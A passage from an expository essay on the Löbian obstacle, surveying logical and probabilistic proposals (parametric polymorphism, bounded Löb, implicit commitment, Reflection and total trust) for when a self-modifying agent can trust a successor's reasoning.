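- Suppose all the axioms are true when κ = n, and take any X(κ) that Tκ proves. Correct proofs from true axioms have true conclusions, so X(n) is true. Now let κ be n + 1 instead. The new axiom requires X(κ − 1) to be true, and this is X(n) again. The theorems of Tκ do not depend on the value of κ, so this covers all of them, and the axioms are true when κ = n + 1.

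From outside the system, we can see that κ could be a million or any larger number, so we can conclude that the city will be safe for as long as we like. The agent cannot conclude this, because κ = 0 is compatible with all its axioms and it therefore cannot prove that κ > 0. It can prove "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent", but not that Tκ is consistent. It cannot rule out that its successors will start to reason inconsistently after κ days, but it approves them anyway because its goal does not extend that far.

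Parametric polymorphism lets trust tile indefinitely without any loss of strength, but it makes only conditional progress on the other aims. If an assistant proves in Tκ a statement that does not mention κ, the agent can conclude only that if κ > 0, the statement is true. This is enough for an agent whose goal is also limited to κ days, but it is odd for beliefs about arithmetic to be conditional on κ.

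Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called these methods technical and said they only partly addressed the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. This seems right. The constructions prove that Löb's theorem does not rule out an endless chain of approvals, but a sensible agent has no reason to believe that set theory is inconsistent, and it is hard to say what κ would represent in an agent's picture of the world.

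### Quit, Continue or Explode

A small model keeps PA as the theory for every agent and tries to get trust from Löb's theorem itself. Agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on take turns, and each one chooses between three actions:

- Quit pays 0 and ends the chain.
- Explode pays −10 and ends the chain.
- Continue pays 2⁻ⁿ to agent Aₙ, plus whatever the next agent's choice pays.

If every agent continues, A₀ receives 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2. If A₀ continues and A₁ explodes, A₀ receives 1 − 10 = −9. To choose, an agent checks whether PA proves that an action yields at least u, starting with the highest values of u. It takes the first action for which PA proves this.

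Suppose A₁ first asks whether exploding pays at least 1. Exploding pays −10, so PA does not prove this (assuming PA is consistent), and A₁ moves on to its next question. A₁ will never explode, but A₀ cannot prove that. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that exploding pays at least 1, and A₁ would explode. Since A₀ cannot prove that PA is consistent, it cannot prove that continuing pays more than −9, but it can prove that quitting pays 0. So A₀ quits as soon as it reaches a question with a value of u above −9 and no higher than 0.

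Now suppose that every agent first checks whether PA proves that continuing is worth at least a threshold just below its full value, such as 1.9 for A₀ and 0.9 for A₁, and that PA can prove that they all do this. Let X be "every agent continues". If PA proved X, it would also prove that continuing meets each agent's threshold. Every agent would then find the proof it looks for and continue, so X would be true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. All the agents therefore continue, for much the same reason that two FairBots cooperate.

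This success depends on the order of the questions. Aₙ₊₁ can safely start by asking whether quitting yields at least u, for some u above 0 but no higher than 2⁻ⁿ. An inconsistency in PA would then make Aₙ₊₁ quit, and Aₙ would still get its 2⁻ⁿ. But if a question about exploding comes before the right question about continuing, the trust disappears, even though no agent would ever explode. An agent designer could perhaps arrange the questions carefully, but it would be strange if whether a successor deserved approval depended on their order.

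### The procrastination paradox

Agents that do manage to trust their successors can have the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, an identical agent faces the same choice tomorrow. The agent reasons as follows:

1. If I wait, then tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
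2. It will wait only if it has proved that a later agent will press the button.
3. I trust its proofs, so in that case a later agent will press the button.
4. Either way, the button will get pressed, so I can wait.

Every later agent reasons in the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

Herreshoff's theories permit this reasoning. Each agent proves that a later one will press the button, and all of them are wrong, so an unsound theory can lead to bad decisions even if it never contradicts itself. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot trust tomorrow's agent, so it presses the button today. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

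The argument can be seen as a bad induction, because it has no base case. A known last day would supply one. If the agents knew that the world would end on day 100, the agent on that day would have no successor to rely on and would have to press the button, so all the earlier agents would be right to wait. This removes the paradox only for agents that can prove there is a last day. An agent with an open-ended future needs some other protection, such as a goal with a deadline.

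### Sound theories for restricted goals

Fallenstein's technical note, which describes work with Paul Christiano, avoids the false beliefs of Herreshoff's list by limiting the kinds of statements about which each theory trusts the next. It constructs an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Consistency is enough to justify trusting the next theory's proofs of statements of the form "for every t, A(t)", where a calculation can settle each case. If such a statement is false, it fails for some t, and the next theory can prove this by calculation. If that theory had also proved the general statement, it would be inconsistent.

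"For every t, the dam is intact on day t" has this form if a computer could in principle calculate what happens to the dam each day. "The button gets pressed on some day" does not, because observing any single day could not prove it false.

Fallenstein and Soares show how to apply this to an agent that wants high total reward over an infinite future. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and count for less the later they come, with weights that add up to a finite total. The agent wants to prove that a proposed action earns at least as much as a default action. It can restate this as the claim that, for every pair of cut-off dates, the action's rewards up to the first date plus the most it could earn afterwards are at least the default's rewards up to the second date. If the rewards and weights are computable, each comparison is a finite calculation, so the claim has the right form. Such an agent can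 justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

They could not extend their techniques to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that rewriting is better than carrying on unchanged. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. With an inconsistent system, it might later accept any plan, including, by luck, the best possible one, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

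Such sequences can provide only limited trust. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y, A(x, y)", where a calculation can settle whether A(x, y) holds for any given x and y. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) begins from the fact that no computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent.

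The button argument gives a quick proof. Suppose there were such a sequence, and let agent n press the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will. "A later agent presses the button" means that there is a later agent m such that no number codes a proof in Tₘ that an agent after m will press it. This statement has the form that 2-consistency covers, so each theory can prove that any statement of this form proved by the next theory is true. By the reasoning above, each theory can then prove that a later agent will press the button. Then no agent presses it, so all the theories have proved something false.

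Łełyk and Walsh ask whether sequences that no program can list might escape this limit, and find that the answer depends partly on how one presents the sequence. However, a program that has to write its own successor can only use sequences it can compute.

A transfinite version of parametric polymorphism, also due to Fallenstein, lets κ be an infinite ordinal, which allows some goals without a fixed deadline. Suppose an agent may put off pressing the button only by passing a smaller ordinal to its successor. An agent that starts with 30 can wait at most 30 days. An agent that starts with ω can also wait, but it must give its successor a finite limit, because every ordinal below ω is finite. Starting with ω + 5 gives the agents five days before they must choose that limit. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so some agent eventually presses the button.

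For the same reason, the agents can prove safety only along finite chains, though these can be of any length. An attempt to construct an infinite chain using a related system failed because the proof required replacing κ with κ − 1, and an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor.

### Weaker beliefs and bounded proofs

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) instead weakens the logic of belief. In KD45, a standard logic of belief, agents never believe contradictions, and whenever they believe something, they also believe that they believe it. Ahrenbach shows that KD45 becomes inconsistent if its agents can consider self-referential sentences. The logic proves that an agent does not believe 0 = 1. The agent therefore believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", since the first part is false, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent believes 0 = 1.

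Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this result. Most of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem are standard in logics of this kind, so whether a logic runs into the obstacle depends mainly on whether it assumes that agents know what they believe. Weakening this assumption may be reasonable for people, who are often unsure what they believe. It helps less with a program that reasons in PA, because whenever PA proves a statement, it can also prove that the proof exists.

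Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves the bounded form of Löb's theorem that makes length-limited FairBots cooperate. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let □_f(k) p(k) mean that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

**If ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a number K such that ⊢ for every k > K, p(k).**

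The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but with the characters counted at each step. Joining two proofs adds only a fixed number of characters, and writing the number k takes about log k characters. The other main source of length is proving that a given proof exists. Critch expects the length of this second proof to be roughly proportional to that of the first in real theorem provers, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k. The result is unintuitive. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two FairBots with a large limit on proof length would cooperate, and all of them got it wrong at first.

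Critch's theorem also shows that the Löbian obstacle to self-modification remains when proofs have to be short. Suppose a parent wants to prove, for every k, that if its successor finds a proof of at most f(k) characters that some action is safe, then the action is safe. The parent can prove this only if it can already prove that the action is safe for all large k. For one fixed limit, the parent could in principle examine every proof the successor might find, much as the capped gate of Moser and colleagues runs every candidate, but it would have to do far more work than the successor it wants to rely on.

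## Whether a missing proof is a reason for distrust

Suppose the water program does without these constructions. It reasons in a system S, and it has written a faster successor that also reasons in S. It then turns the successor down by the following argument:

1. I should install a successor only if I can prove that its reasoning is sound.
2. I cannot prove that this successor's reasoning is sound.
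3. So I should not install this successor.

Löb's theorem guarantees line 2 if S is consistent. Line 1 has consequences that a prudent agent should not accept, even though it sounds like ordinary prudence.

### The parity objection

If the program rejects the successor, its current version will make tomorrow's decisions, and that version also reasons in S. Keeping the old version is therefore a choice of successor too, even though nothing new is installed. Weaver observes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that a self-modifying machine cannot affirm even the soundness of the reasoning it already uses. So line 1 counts against keeping the old version as much as against installing the new one.

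The program can prove the soundness of some systems weaker than S, so if it follows line 1, it should reject an equally strong successor and accept a weaker one. It is hard to see what the program would gain from this. The proof that the weaker system is sound is itself a proof in S, so it should not reassure a program that doubts S. Without that doubt, the program has no reason to move to a weaker system. A weaker system does have fewer assumptions that could be false, but it has fewer whether or not anyone can prove it sound.

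A proof in S that S is sound would give the program very little reason to trust S, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own soundness. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, asks whether arguments for soundness are cogent, and connects this to a dispute in the philosophy of perception. Liberals think that someone who sees a red wall can justifiably believe it is red without first having a reason to think their eyes work, while conservatives think the person needs such a reason first. A liberal about mathematics can start from justified axioms and argue from them to their soundness. For a conservative, that argument can't provide the justification we need, because we must already be justified in believing the axioms are sound before we can rely on them. On either view, a proof of soundness isn't what makes it reasonable to start relying on a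 system. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly takes Löb's theorem to show only that an agent cannot claim a priori that its reasoning is sound.

The new version could still reach a contradiction much sooner than the old one. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) mentions "almost-consistent" theories, in which any proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to carry out. If S were like this, the old version might run for centuries without reaching a contradiction that a much faster successor reached in a week. This is a reason for caution about the faster processor, but the program would have the same reason if it bought more computing time for its current version.

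A successor that reasons in a stronger system, however, has at least one axiom that the program does not use, and the program's reliance on S does not automatically cover that axiom. So the program can decline a stronger successor until it has a reason to believe the new axiom, without also distrusting its own reasoning. The hardest case is a successor whose only new axioms are the soundness schema for S. The program already acts on whatever S proves, so it would be odd for it to remain undecided about whether those results are true.

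### The implicit commitment thesis

Logicians know a version of this puzzle without machines. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, calls it the mystery of reflection: anyone who accepts a system S ought to believe that S is sound, but S cannot prove this. The same is true of S₁, which is S plus its soundness schema.

Logicians call the towers of systems that Turing and Feferman built progressions. Feferman described the later systems as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Climbing past the finite levels requires an ordering of the levels, and in an "autonomous" progression, a theorist may use an ordering only after proving, at a lower level, that it contains no infinite descent. Halbach notes that one can climb from PA through at least all the levels below ε₀. A chain of agents that demand proof has to go down such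 a tower. If Feferman was right, agents could go up it instead, and each parent would already be committed to accepting its successor's new axioms.

Walter Dean named the underlying claim the implicit commitment thesis: anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements that do not follow from those axioms, such as its soundness schema. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) derives a version of it from two principles. Roughly, they are:

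- If a weak theory can verify that two lists of axioms are equivalent, accepting either list brings the same commitments.
- If a list verifiably contains A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, anyone who accepts the list is committed to "for every n, A(n)".

For any statement X and any number m, S proves the sentence "if m codes a proof of X in S, then X". If m does code a proof of X, then S proves X, and if it doesn't, S proves that it doesn't. Adding these sentences to S as axioms therefore doesn't change what S can prove, so by the first principle it doesn't change any commitments. By the second principle, anyone who accepts S is committed to the soundness schema for X, "for every m, if m codes a proof of X in S, then X".

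A critic could reject the second principle because it allows inferring a general statement from all its instances, which S itself cannot always do. Brauer argues for a more limited thesis that does not rely on this principle. Suppose someone is mathematically certain of the axioms of S, meaning that they have no mathematical grounds for doubting them. To doubt "if S proves X, then X", they would need a plausible scenario in which X follows from the axioms but is false. In any such scenario, at least one axiom would also be false, which they have no grounds to suspect. So they are in a position to be certain of the soundness schema as well.

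If this is right, line 1 of the water program's argument requires more than certainty, because the program could be certain that its successor is sound without having a proof. But the argument for that certainty applies only if the program recognises the successor's axioms, as the successor's code describes them, as ones it accepts. The program must also be certain of its axioms. A program that only finds them very plausible would need another argument, and Brauer doubts that a similar one would work for much weaker justification.

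Leon Horsten's *On reflection* (2021) defends a kind of warrant that does not depend on proof. It quotes Tyler Burge on the consistency of arithmetic: "no proof of it adds significantly to the ground for our belief". Halbach replies that soundness proofs are not trivial and that people have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic, which is a fair warning for anyone who writes axioms into a machine.

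### Grounds for stopping at one's own system

Dean denies that the thesis holds in general, because some theories seem to be "epistemically stable". A theory is stable if there is a coherent reason for accepting it that does not also require accepting statements the theory cannot prove. An agent with such a reason could trust its own reasoning and still refuse a stronger successor on principle.

One of Dean's examples is William Tait's account of finitism. Tait's finitist accepts only functions that one can construct step by step from finite sequences, which leads to primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA. Kreisel and Lévy showed that adding to a still weaker system its own soundness schema, in the version that covers statements with a variable, yields all of PA's induction axioms. The finitist has no grounds for accepting those axioms. Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that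 PA contains just the truths we can perceive from our grasp of the structure of the whole numbers. To see that PA is consistent, we also need the concept of a proof in PA, which is not part of that structure. Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, add the case of Edward Nelson, who doubted that raising one number to the power of another always gives a number. In a system that suits Nelson's view, even assuming that whatever pure logic proves is true would yield all of PA.

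Brauer answers that Tait's finitist can accept each axiom of PRA but lacks the general concept of a function, and so cannot recognise PRA as a whole as something to accept. Brauer concedes more to Isaacson, allowing that a very clever animal might grasp the axioms of PA and reason with them without having the concept of proof. Such an animal would have no commitment to the soundness schema. The exception probably doesn't cover the water program, because that program has to understand what its successor's proof checker does.

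Nicolai and Piazza divide the commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts a system is committed to its "semantic core", a set of principles about truth that includes the statement that all the system's axioms are true. Any further commitments depend on why they accepted the system. The core does not prove soundness, the claim that every theorem is true. The axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, but getting from there to soundness takes an induction about truth, on the length of proofs. The induction axioms of S cover only statements about numbers, and Nicolai and Piazza do not extend them. The core therefore proves nothing new about numbers, and even a finitist can accept it. On this account, we cannot say whether the water program ought to accept a successor that reasons in S₁ until we know why the program accepts S.

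Halbach worries that such commitments could add up to a contradiction. Suppose we add to PA a truth predicate that obeys the usual rules (for example, "not A" is true exactly when A is not) and also applies to sentences about truth. The resulting system proves nothing false about numbers. We can then add the statement that everything this system proves is true, and repeat this step for each new system. After any finite number of steps, the system still proves only true statements about numbers. But the system that combines all these stages proves that some number lacks a certain property, while also proving for each particular number that it has the property. Adding the statement that everything this combined system proves is true makes it inconsistent.

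Halbach suspects that implicit commitment "is a delusion". On this view, we tacitly adopt a theory of truth, use it to construct an informal proof of soundness, and then forget that we needed the theory. If so, a program that moves from S to S₁ takes on a new assumption and needs support for it. Such support is easy to find for PA but may be much harder to find for less familiar systems.

### Warranted assertibility

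Weaver lets an agent affirm its own reasoning by replacing truth with warranted assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, that justification is a proof in the informal sense, which need not belong to any particular formal system.

Weaver's axioms describe how assertibility combines with logical words. For example, "for every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when each A(n) is. An agent may infer "A is assertible" from A, because anyone who has a proof should be able to recognise it as one. The axioms do not include the reverse, "if A is assertible, then A", because an agent who accepted it would be accepting all proofs as sound at once, including proofs that rely on this principle. An agent also may not assume that every statement either is assertible or is not.

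These restrictions keep self-reference from causing inconsistency. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but we can also infer from L that L is assertible. This is a contradiction, so L is false. If we also had the principle "if L is assertible, then L", we could conclude from L being false that L is not assertible. That is L itself, so we would have proved both L and its negation. Without this principle, the argument shows only that L is false.

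An agent can use a system that extends S with the assertibility axioms and a further axiom stating that all the others are assertible. It can then reason about any of the system's proofs line by line. The axioms are assertible, and any line that follows from assertible lines is assertible too. The agent can therefore prove, within the system, that everything the system proves is assertible. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the agent cannot infer A from "A is assertible".

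To use this result, the agent needs a new rule for action under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. When an assistant reports a proof of A, the agent can then conclude that A is assertible and act without checking the proof. If the agent can show that each A(n) is provable, then each A(n) is assertible, and so is "for every n, A(n)". The rule also covers Freer's case, in which the agent has proved "either A is true or A is provable", because A is assertible either way.

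An agent with bad axioms can affirm itself in the same way. Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, the extended system never proves a false statement about numbers, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. But if S is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the agent still proves that all its theorems are assertible.

A successor that acts is harder to permit than one that only thinks. If the successor only proves theorems, the parent can consider each result and decide what to do. The water program could keep to this arrangement by letting itself rewrite its theorem prover but not the code that controls the pumps. If the successor acts, the parent has to approve it in advance by proving that installing it will achieve the goal. But the parent can prove only that, if it installs the successor, it is assertible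 that the goal will be achieved. Relaxing the standard for both agents to "it is assertible that the goal will be achieved" does not help, because the parent can then prove only that it is assertible that the relaxed standard will be met.

Weaver therefore gives each agent a different standard. The first must prove that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over, the second κ₂ times over, and so on, where each κ is one larger than the next. Approving a successor adds one layer of assertibility, and the difference of one allows for it, so every agent can approve the next while using the same formal system. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease by one forever, but the axioms are consistent because ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has any solution without such oddities.

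### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach changes the logic of belief instead of the rule for action. The two Löb-safe logics drop positive introspection (an agent that believes X also believes that it believes X) and negative introspection (an agent that does not believe X believes that it does not). They drop both axioms for knowledge too. Ahrenbach keeps the axioms that what an agent knows is true, that it believes what it knows, and that its beliefs do not contradict each other. One logic adds that an agent that believes X does not believe that it fails to know X. The other adds only that such an agent does not know that it fails to know X. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom, that an agent that believes X also believes that it knows X, because it would bring back positive introspection.

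Dropping introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but a shorter argument still creates a problem. Halbach uses it to show that no consistent system can prove its own soundness schema, and it also applies to knowledge. For knowledge, the argument starts with a sentence G, defined as "I do not know G".

1. If I know G, then G is true, because whatever I know is true.
2. If G is true, then I do not know G.
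3. So I do not know G.
4. This is G itself, so I have proved G.
5. I know whatever I have proved, so I know G, which contradicts line 3.

Both of Ahrenbach's logics include the axiom behind line 1 and the rule behind line 5, and Ahrenbach insists that realistic agents can consider self-referential sentences. So Ahrenbach's account of knowledge is inconsistent for the agents it is meant to describe. This argument does not affect the account of belief, since beliefs can be false. But the proposal mostly fails to address the Löbian obstacle, because it describes what one agent believes about its own beliefs and includes no successor whose reasoning the agent has to approve.

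A machine whose knowledge is always true can have some trust in itself. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2015) recounts that Timothy Carlson proved William Reinhardt's conjecture that such a machine can know both that it is truthful and that it is a machine. It cannot also know which program it is, because it could then restate its truthfulness as the soundness schema for that program, and Löb's theorem would apply. A person who has never seen the rules behind their own reasoning might be in the same position as Carlson's machine, but the water program is not, because it can read its own source code.

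## When to defer to one's own later beliefs

People rely on each other's judgement all the time without proving that it is sound. Someone who hears a good forecaster put the chance of rain at 70% will usually adopt that figure. An agent could likewise treat its successor as an expert whose opinions are evidence about the world. But the agent has to decide how much to trust those opinions before the successor exists.

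In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict rule for this, called Reflection:

**P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x**

If Ada found out today that she will be 90% confident in a claim tomorrow, she should be 90% confident in it now. If she doesn't know how confident she will be, her confidence now should be the average of the possible levels, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if she thinks she is equally likely to be 90% or 30% confident tomorrow, she should be 60% confident now.

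### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her credence in A will be 0.9 tomorrow. Given that it will be, her present credence in A is only 0.6, which violates Reflection. A bookmaker offers her three bets:

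1. Today, Ada sells a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if A is true. The sale is void unless her credence tomorrow is 0.9.
2. Today, she also bets $15 at even odds that her credence tomorrow will be 0.9.
3. If her credence tomorrow is 0.9, she buys an identical ticket for $90.

Each bet is fair according to her credences when she makes it. If her credence becomes 0.9, the two tickets cancel out, so she loses $30 on them and wins $15 on the second bet. If it doesn't, she loses only the $15 on the second bet. She ends up $15 poorer in both cases, whether or not A is true.

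A similar betting argument supports conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, a person who learns E sets their new credence in A to their previous credence in A given E. Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection* that counterexamples to Reflection are worrying because, if the betting argument fails to establish Reflection, it may fail to establish conditionalization too.

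### Later selves that one should not believe

David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain they will take LSQ tonight knows what they will believe tomorrow. Reflection therefore requires them to be 99% confident now that they can fly, even though taking the drug is no evidence that they can.

Ordinary forgetting can also make your later beliefs a poor guide to what you should believe now. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget what you had tonight. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten, so your later credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. You should not lower your credence to 0.1 now, while you can see the spaghetti in front of you.

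Van Fraassen (1995) says that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would impair his judgement, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders. He was right to give his later opinion no weight. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) recounts van Fraassen's reply that a person's epistemic self ceases to exist in such cases. Spohn finds this strange. The reply would also be little help to Ada, because she would have to decide whether her epistemic self survives the operation before she could use the principle.

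A later self can be rational and still hold a belief that the present self should not adopt. Frank Arntzenius described monks who toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, the monks will replace the traveller's memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. A traveller on the mountain path sees the mountains and is certain of the route. On arrival, this traveller will be only 50% confident of having come through them, because a traveller who came by sea would also remember mountains. That doubt is reasonable even though nobody has tampered with the traveller's memory, but the traveller should not share it while on the path. Similarly, if Ada's implant might alter memories, her successor could have good reason to doubt accurate memories.

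People in these examples are still vulnerable to the bookmaker's bets, but Briggs argues that this reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. Believing both A and not-A is incoherent because they can't both be true, but a person can coherently suspect that they have contradictory beliefs, since people sometimes do.

Briggs tests for the difference by holding a person's actual bets fixed and asking how they would turn out in other possible worlds. Suppose Ada's credence tomorrow is not 0.9, so she makes only the first two bets. In a world where her credence was 0.9 and A was false, those two bets would have earned her $75. They lose only because of how her beliefs developed, so they don't show that her present beliefs are inconsistent. By the same test, the bets against people who violate conditionalization do show incoherence.

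Other work supports the verdict on Reflection but agrees less about conditionalization. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes that a person is incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for the probability axioms passes this test, the argument for Reflection fails it, and the case of conditionalization remains open. Michael Rescorla shows in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) that the argument for Reflection depends on dubious assumptions about infallibility. Without them, a person who violates Reflection faces no sure loss if they update by conditionalization, but still faces one if they follow another rule. Van Fraassen's reply, *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), examines how Rescorla weakens both the idea of a sure loss and the conditions on what agents know about themselves.

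### Judging the process

The obvious repair is to defer only to later selves whose beliefs will have improved. Briggs makes this precise by showing that Reflection holds if a person is certain that they will update by conditionalization and that everything they take as evidence will be true. This follows from the laws of probability and some idealizing assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of one's present credences, without any appeal to bets.

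Few people can be certain of either condition, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

**P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − D**

D is the amount by which the person now expects a later credence of x to exceed what the evidence will support. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, and that otherwise he will guess. You also know that he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. If he reports heads, he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, but your later credence will be 1, so D is 0.05. With LSQ, D is almost as large as the later credence of 0.99, so you can ignore your later opinion.

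In a sense the formula is trivial, because D always equals the gap between x and the present conditional credence. Like Bayes's theorem, it is useful because it breaks a difficult judgement into easier parts.

Another of Briggs's examples closely resembles Ada's choice. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where the professors think people may to some extent choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave as a believer in God. The agnostic should defer to that later belief if the university would teach them to notice evidence they now miss, but not if it would ruin their standards of evidence. If it would do some of each, they should defer in part.

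But Briggs's account cannot cover an education that gave the student good reason to question conditionalization itself. This gap is serious for self-modification because a much better reasoner might discover a better rule for learning, and the present agent would count every use of that rule as an error.

Spohn adds that after an unfavourable change, such as forgetting or getting drunk, the later self should defer to the earlier one. A diary note about the spaghetti would make this possible. Spohn lets the person judge whether a change is favourable, and assumes that this judgement stays the same throughout. That assumption is reasonable for a night of drinking, which the drinker will probably regret in the morning. It is much less safe for Ada's implant. Before the operation, she might think the implant would impair her judgement, while her later self might think the implant had improved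 it. Each would then have grounds to trust her own beliefs over the other's.

### Ada's verdict on her successor's verdict

Let A be the claim that a certain company's shares will double in value within ten years. Ada's credence in A is 0.5. She gives a credence of 0.8 to the implant working, in which case her successor's verdicts on questions like this will be right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. She gives the remaining 0.2 to the implant making the verdicts no better than a coin toss. If her successor's verdict is that A is true, Ada's credence in A should be:

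(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 + 0.10 = **0.82**

The weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 after the verdict because both kinds of implant are equally likely to produce a verdict for A.

Now suppose Ada thinks that a faulty implant would make the verdicts always wrong:

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0) = **0.72**

The successor gives the same verdict in both calculations, perhaps with the same confidence. The calculations differ only in Ada's present opinion about how the implant might fail. If she gave 0.8 to the always-wrong implant and 0.2 to the working one, the result would be 0.18, and a verdict for A would be evidence against A.

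Ada can learn more by asking the successor questions whose answers she can check than by listening to it insist that the implant works, since a successor with a faulty implant might insist just as strongly. Suppose again that a faulty implant does no better than a coin toss, and that the successor answers five yes-or-no questions whose answers Ada has sealed in an envelope. A working implant would get all five right with a probability of about 0.59, and a coin toss with a probability of about 0.03. If the successor gets them all right, Ada's credence that the implant works should rise from 0.8 to about 0.99, and a verdict for A should then raise her credence in A to 0.89. This assumes that the implant is as reliable about share prices as it is about the questions in the envelope, and the present Ada again has to decide whether that is plausible.

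If the successor is 90% confident after each verdict, Ada violates Reflection in both of the original calculations, with a D of 0.08 in the first and 0.18 in the second, but this gives her no reason to refuse the implant. She estimates that by following the verdicts she would win an even-money bet on A 82% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second, compared with 50% on her own. She disagrees with her successor about how confident to be, but the implant would still make her better informed.

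### Total trust

Reflection also breaks down when an expert is unsure of being the expert. Suppose Ada wants to defer to the best reasoner in town, who is only 70% sure of being the best. Once Ada supposes that this person is the best reasoner, she must be 100% sure of it under that supposition, so she cannot adopt all of the expert's opinions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts modest.

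A popular fix is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that their opinions are the expert's. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. An expert might, for example, give a credence of 0.8 to whichever of two possibilities is false. Learning that these are the expert's opinions would reveal which possibility is true, so the expert would then be right about everything. The rule therefore allows you to defer to this expert, even though they would lose every even-money bet they made for you.

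Dorst and colleagues start instead from decisions. You defer to an expert if, whatever choice you face, you would rather have it made using the expert's credences than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called total trust:

**E₀(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t**

E₀(X) is your own estimate of X, and E₁(X) is the expert's. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, yours should be at least t too. For a claim, let X be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so that an estimate of X is a credence in the claim. Total trust is narrower than the trust defined at the start, because it concerns only the expert's beliefs.

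You totally trust an expert exactly when you expect their estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues also salvage part of the betting argument. If a bookmaker must fix in advance the options you will have before and after your beliefs change, and you can always decline to bet, the bookmaker can guarantee you a loss only if you do not totally trust your later credences.

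For experts who are certain of their own expertise, totally trusting them on every subject amounts to Reflection. But people nearly always defer on only some subjects, and then total trust and Reflection differ. The LessWrong post *local trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster named Alice. When she is 75% confident of rain, you become only 70% confident, because she is a little overconfident at that level. But when you learn only that she is at least 75% confident, you become 75% confident, because this includes the days when she is certain. So you would let her decide any bet on rain for you, even though you don't adopt all her credences.

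Ada does not totally trust a successor that becomes 90% confident in A after a verdict for A, when she would be only 82% confident. Suppose a ticket that pays $100 if A is true costs $85. Her successor would buy it, but Ada expects it to be worth only $82 given that verdict. If her successor remembered that the implant might be faulty and stopped at 82%, she would totally trust it about A. She would also totally trust a more cautious successor that stopped at 70%, because she would expect every bet it accepted to be good, even though it would miss some good bets.

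With Alice, you can do better still by hearing her forecast and then correcting it to 70% yourself. Ada can't do this after the operation, because her successor would have to correct her own credences. Unless Ada leaves instructions, as Ulysses did, she has to rely on those credences as they are. Total trust is therefore a better test for self-modification than for deciding whose opinions to adopt, since Ada is deciding whether to hand over her decisions.

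### Why probability weakens the Löbian obstacle

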